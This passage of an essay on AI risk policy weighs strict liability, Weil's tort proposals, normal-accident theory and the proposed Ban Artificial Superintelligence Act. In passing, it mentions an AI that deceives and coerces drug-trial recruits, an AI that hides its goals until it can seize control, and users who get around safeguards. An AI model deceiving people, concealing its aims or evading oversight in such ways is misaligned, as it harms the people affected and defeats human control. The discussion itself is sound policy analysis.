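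The wording of the rule comes from the Restatements, summaries of the law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow. The first, in 1938, covered uncommon activities with a risk of serious harm that "cannot be eliminated by the exercise of the utmost care", as quoted in a court opinion on Justia. The second replaced this with six factors for courts to weigh, including one that *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Sykes, 2007) quotes as "inability to eliminate the risk by the exercise of reasonable care". The third has only two requirements, according to teaching materials from Lewis & Clark Law School: the activity must not be in common usage, and it must pose a foreseeable and serious physical danger "even when reasonable care is exercised by all actors".

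This is very close to the idealized-engineering test. The court assumes that everyone takes reasonable care, then looks for a highly significant risk that remains. This idealization is modest, roughly level 1 on the scale at most. It isn't circular for accidents, because a court can describe reasonable care by listing what people did. For example, a blaster may have measured the charge, covered it with heavy mats and cleared the street, and a stone may still have gone through a window.

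The rule seems circular when applied to deliberate harm. A terrorist who uses AI to make a weapon is not taking reasonable care, so a world where all actors take reasonable care has no terrorists. On a literal reading, the rule therefore excludes misuse by assumption, and a court would need some other reason to make a developer strictly liable for a user's crime.

Courts also need to decide who loses when nobody knows whether care would be enough. vLex's *Section 16.35 Reasonable Care Would Have Removed the Danger* (2016) reports that many courts treat this factor of the second Restatement as decisive. It quotes a federal court in Nebraska, which found nothing in the record to establish that a company could not reduce its plant's emissions, or manage them safely, by taking due care. That uncertainty counted against the plaintiff, but it could have counted against the company if the company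 had been required to prove that care would be enough. Neither side can prove much about advanced AI now, so who bears the burden of proof may matter more than the test itself.

The common-usage requirement again raises the problem of choosing a class. Driving kills many people even when drivers are careful, but it is so common that victims have to prove negligence. Using a chatbot is common too, while only a few companies train the most advanced models. Shavell (2024) argues for dropping this requirement, which would remove the need to choose between these two activities.

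A verdict under this rule can also change as engineers learn more. *Artificial Intelligence as an Abnormally Dangerous Activity* (2024) applies the six factors to AI and concludes that one high-risk tool may qualify. It notes that when nuclear energy was new, people also considered it unpredictable and therefore abnormally dangerous. The legal verdict is thus much weaker than a finding of inherent risk, because it means only that today's reasonable care leaves too much danger.

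### Weil's case for strict liability

The law professor Gabriel Weil needs only this weaker finding for his argument in *Your AI Breaks It?* that courts should treat creating powerful AI systems that nobody understands like blasting or keeping a pet tiger. Under present law, a company that carries out the standard training and tests before releasing a model is unlikely to be liable if someone gets around its safeguards and uses it to run a huge scam, probably even if the company's engineers knew the safeguards wouldn't hold.

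In negligence cases, courts examine how carefully people do something, but seldom whether they should do it at all. After a car accident, a court will ask if the driver was speeding or drunk, but not whether the trip was worth the danger or whether the driver needed such a large car. Strict liability makes the person creating the danger consider those questions. Suppose a company expects to earn $50 million from a system that will cause $80 million of harm despite reasonable care. If the company is liable only for negligence, it will release the system. If it is strictly liable, it would lose $30 million by releasing the system, so it has a reason to wait. If the system would earn $100 million and cause the same harm, it would still be worth releasing, because the company could compensate the victims and make a profit.

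Nobody can collect compensation after human extinction, and a company that kills a million people will go bankrupt long before it has paid for the harm. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, therefore wants courts to award extra damages when a smaller accident reveals that a much larger one could have happened. In Weil's example, an AI recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving and coercing them. A hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, or $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that catastrophe is $2 billion, so each participant receives a further $20 million.

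This sum is right only if deploying such a system almost always leads to a lawsuit of this kind. If only one deployment in ten does, a $2 billion penalty costs the company an average of $200 million per deployment, a tenth of the expected harm. To match that harm, the penalty would have to be $20 billion, which many companies could not pay. Weil recognises the general problem. If there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages can account for a catastrophe 1,000 times as large as the biggest harm anyone can insure, but if there are only ten, damages probably can't deter the worst risks.

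Near misses may be especially rare for the risk that most worries Yudkowsky and Kokotajlo, an AI that hides its goals until it can win. Courts would have nothing to punish beforehand. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this, but accepts that other policies might be needed if near misses turned out to be unlikely. He also concedes that a company might cheaply prevent small accidents without doing much to prevent large ones.

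Weil is replying to Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung, who would use tort law mainly to fill gaps until regulators take over. They worry that strict liability would slow innovation, that courts move too slowly, and that reckless developers would ignore the threat of lawsuits. Weil answers that developers should hold back when the harm outweighs the benefit, and that legislators could state the rules in advance and require liability insurance. A developer could then deploy a system only if it persuaded an insurer to cover the risk or raised enough capital to cover it itself.

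The insurance requirement is the most promising of these answers because it doesn't depend on the developer's caution. But insurers, like juries under Weil's scheme, would have to estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened. Weil replies that regulators face the same difficulty earlier, before anything has gone wrong. That is a good argument for liability over detailed rules, but it does little to show that anyone's estimate will be accurate.

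In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil says that most objections come from people who doubt either that AI could cause a catastrophe or that his proposals are politically feasible. But liability also has built-in limits. If one company publishes research that lets its rivals catch up, and another then cuts corners and causes an accident, no victim could plausibly sue the first. Krueger's structural risks are largely of this kind.

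### Normal accidents and reliable organisations

The standard of reasonable care is based on the assumption that careful people can at least make accidents less likely. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued in *Normal Accidents* (1984) that in some systems even very good management would not prevent serious accidents. He had studied the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve there had stuck open, but a light on the control panel showed only that the signal to close it had been sent. The operators thought the reactor had too much water and cut back its emergency cooling.

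Perrow argued that serious accidents, though rare, are a normal result of how a system is built if it is both complex and tightly coupled. A system is complex if its parts can affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can quickly see. It is tightly coupled if a failure in one part spreads to others before anyone can step in. Staff on the spot need freedom to investigate and improvise when a system is complex, but they need to follow procedures from above immediately when it is tightly coupled. Perrow thought that one organisation can't do both well, and that adding safety devices gives the system more parts that can interact unexpectedly.

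Perrow's claim is about inherent risk, at least for organisations run by people, but he did not conclude that people should give up every system that carries it. He weighed each system's potential for catastrophe against what people would lose by doing without it. He wanted to abandon nuclear weapons and nuclear power, restrict marine transport and genetic engineering, and tolerate chemical plants and air traffic while improving them.

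Calling a technology's risk inherent doesn't settle whether to abandon it, as the later record of nuclear power shows. Chernobyl and Fukushima support Perrow's prediction that serious accidents would keep happening. Yet Weil points out that nuclear power has been much safer than coal or gas, and about as safe as wind and solar. Perrow may have been right about the accidents but wrong to recommend abandoning the technology.

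In the 1980s, Todd La Porte, Karlene Roberts and Gene Rochlin studied organisations that seemed to avoid the accidents Perrow thought inevitable. These "high-reliability organisations" included air traffic control and the crews of American aircraft carriers. On a carrier, officers give the orders in quiet periods, but when planes are landing, authority shifts to whoever knows most about the problem, and even a junior sailor can stop a landing. In one well-known story, a sailor on the *Carl Vinson* reported losing a tool on deck, where a jet engine could have sucked it in. Planes in the air had to land elsewhere until someone found the tool, and the sailor received a formal commendation the next day.

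Scott Sagan compared the two theories in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), using the history of American nuclear weapons. He found many near misses, though he had expected the record to favour the optimists. During the Cuban missile crisis, a guard in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing a fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring made the alarm sound as the order for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. An officer stopped them on the runway.

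Researchers have applied both theories to AI. Bianchi, Cercas Curry and Hovy argue in *Artificial Intelligence Accidents Waiting to Happen?* (2023) that AI systems are already complex and will become tightly coupled as more of them interact directly. They think a normal accident is only a matter of time under the current approach. Thomas Dietterich argues in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018) that in high-risk uses the people and the AI together must function as a high-reliability organisation.

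Dietterich's standard suits many organisations, such as hospitals, where staff can report small errors and learn from them. A frontier AI company would find it harder to meet. Carrier crews became reliable by doing much the same job for decades and learning from accidents that most of the fleet survived. An AI company replaces its main product every few months, and its new models may fail in new ways. It also can't become reliable at a critical attempt through practice, and neither can anyone else. The carriers show that good organisation can achieve a lot at level 1, but they are weak evidence about risks of grade 3.

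### Anthropic on its own conditions

Developers don't generally claim to work under ideal conditions. Axios' *How Anthropic teaches Claude to be "good"* (2026) reports that in January 2026 Anthropic released an updated constitution for Claude, which describes the values and character it wants its models to have. In it, Anthropic writes that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably develop advanced AI with more caution, less commercial pressure and more attention to whether AI systems matter morally, and that it is not creating Claude "the way an idealized actor would in an idealized world".

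The last phrase idealizes both the developer and everyone else. Anthropic lists competition, shortage of time and resources, and immature science among the constraints on its work. Given enough time, a perfect developer might overcome the immaturity of the science, but it would still have rivals. So even by the company's own account, much of the gap between its practice and the ideal is outside its control.

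The harm in this passage is also unusual, because Anthropic is partly concerned about harm to Claude itself. It apologises for any it is causing unnecessarily, if Claude turns out to be the kind of being that can be wronged. Most uses of the test count only harm to people. A tester who also counted harm to AI systems might find that some harm remained even with a perfectly obedient and perfectly safe model.

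A civilization that approached AI "quite differently" might take thirty years to develop it, or might decide not to build some systems at all, so the passage doesn't amount to an admission that the risks are merely operational. Anthropic defends its own strategy as a bet that taking part and trying to shape AI positively is better than abstaining. Whether the bet is sound depends on what would happen if Anthropic stopped, which the test doesn't address.

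The bet is harder to accept because more than one company is making it. Scher and colleagues observe that Elon Musk has similarly said he is building AI because others would build it without him. If several companies each join the race because the others are in it, each may be right about its own choice, yet together they create the conditions that Anthropic regrets. Scher and colleagues call this a collective action problem, which is why they look to governments to solve it.

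### Resilience and ordinary regulation

Narayanan and Kapoor are much less alarmed. They argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it by familiar means such as limiting a system's permissions, monitoring it and building in fail-safes. They want governments to concentrate on resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. This fits their argument that a model can't tell which emails are part of a phishing attack, since email filters and web browsers can still prevent the harm when the model can't.

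Narayanan and Kapoor oppose confining powerful AI to a few trusted developers. Such limits are hard to enforce and make everyone dependent on a few companies, so one company's failure affects the whole of society. They prefer policies that help whether or not the pessimists are right, and they think drastic measures against superintelligence would do real damage if AI turned out to be a normal technology.

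Scher and colleagues reply that defence can't always keep up. A biological weapon may be cheap to make and almost impossible to defend against. Even where defenders would eventually win, there may be a dangerous period before they do. For example, AI might learn to attack power grids and hospitals before anyone has used it to secure them all.

Narayanan and Kapoor cite uncertainty as a reason to avoid drastic measures, while Scher and colleagues cite it as a reason to avoid an irreversible mistake. The better policy depends on whether people could still respond after the first very bad failure. If they could, resilience is a sensible answer even to an inherent risk, just as cities accept that there will be fires and pay for fire brigades. Otherwise, resilience offers little protection, even against a risk that another ten years of engineering would have removed.

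### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the United States Congress in September 2026. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that the bill would ban superintelligence permanently but pause other advanced AI only until a new federal department had set safety rules. In effect, the bill treats the risk from superintelligence as inherent and the risk from other advanced AI as operational.

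*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, defines superintelligence by its capabilities, as AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. A company that broke the ban could face a "corporate death penalty", and a person could face up to 20 years in prison.

Under this definition, a perfectly aligned superintelligence would be just as illegal as a misaligned one. That makes sense if the main danger is the power such a system would give its owners, because better alignment wouldn't reduce that power. But in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, the senator says he wants to ban systems "that humanity cannot fully control". If engineers learned to control them, the ban would remain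 in force without this justification.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus opposes the bill largely on these grounds. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (2026), he could accept a pause of several years, but considers a permanent ban by one country too broad and certain to leave America behind. He prefers wording by Anthony Aguirre, under which developers could build more powerful systems once they could "demonstrate with high assurance to a capable independent authority" that alignment, control and oversight were sufficient. This gives companies a reason to do the research and, unlike the Nebraska court's approach to the emissions, puts the burden of proof on them. It also relies on the authority not to approve a dangerous system by mistake.

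Scher and colleagues, who want a halt, give some support to the worry about acting alone. They estimate that if America paused, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. The bill makes it American policy to seek international agreements, but the ban would take effect whether or not any were reached.

Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects to the bill's breadth. Besides superintelligence, the bill would ban any system with one of six "precursor" traits, the first being the ability to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. The sponsors have said that today's models can automate research, so the bill would apparently outlaw models already in use. A supporter could answer that a ban must take effect early because nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. That justifies some safety margin, but it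 doesn't show that the ban should be based on this trait. In November, Casar proposed a narrower bill against recursive self-improvement, in which AI designs better AI, and thought it might attract some Republican support.

### Matching the response to the risk

The table below suggests responses for each combination of verdict and prospects. "The needed level" is the risk's grade on the scale of idealizations.

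| Verdict | Likelihood of reaching the needed level in time | Reasonable responses |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | High, because the remedy is known and affordable | Require the remedy, and hold anyone who neglects it liable |
| Operational | Uncertain, but people would survive a failure | Strict liability, compulsory insurance, resilience and more research |
| Operational | Low, and people might not survive a failure | Halt development until developers can show that they have reached the level |
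| Inherent, with harm that is small or worth bearing | None | Allow the system, warn people about it and compensate the victims |
| Inherent, with harm that could be catastrophic | None | Ban that class of system and look for a safer kind that does the same job |
| Unknown | Unknown | Put the burden of proof on whichever side's mistake would be harder to reverse |
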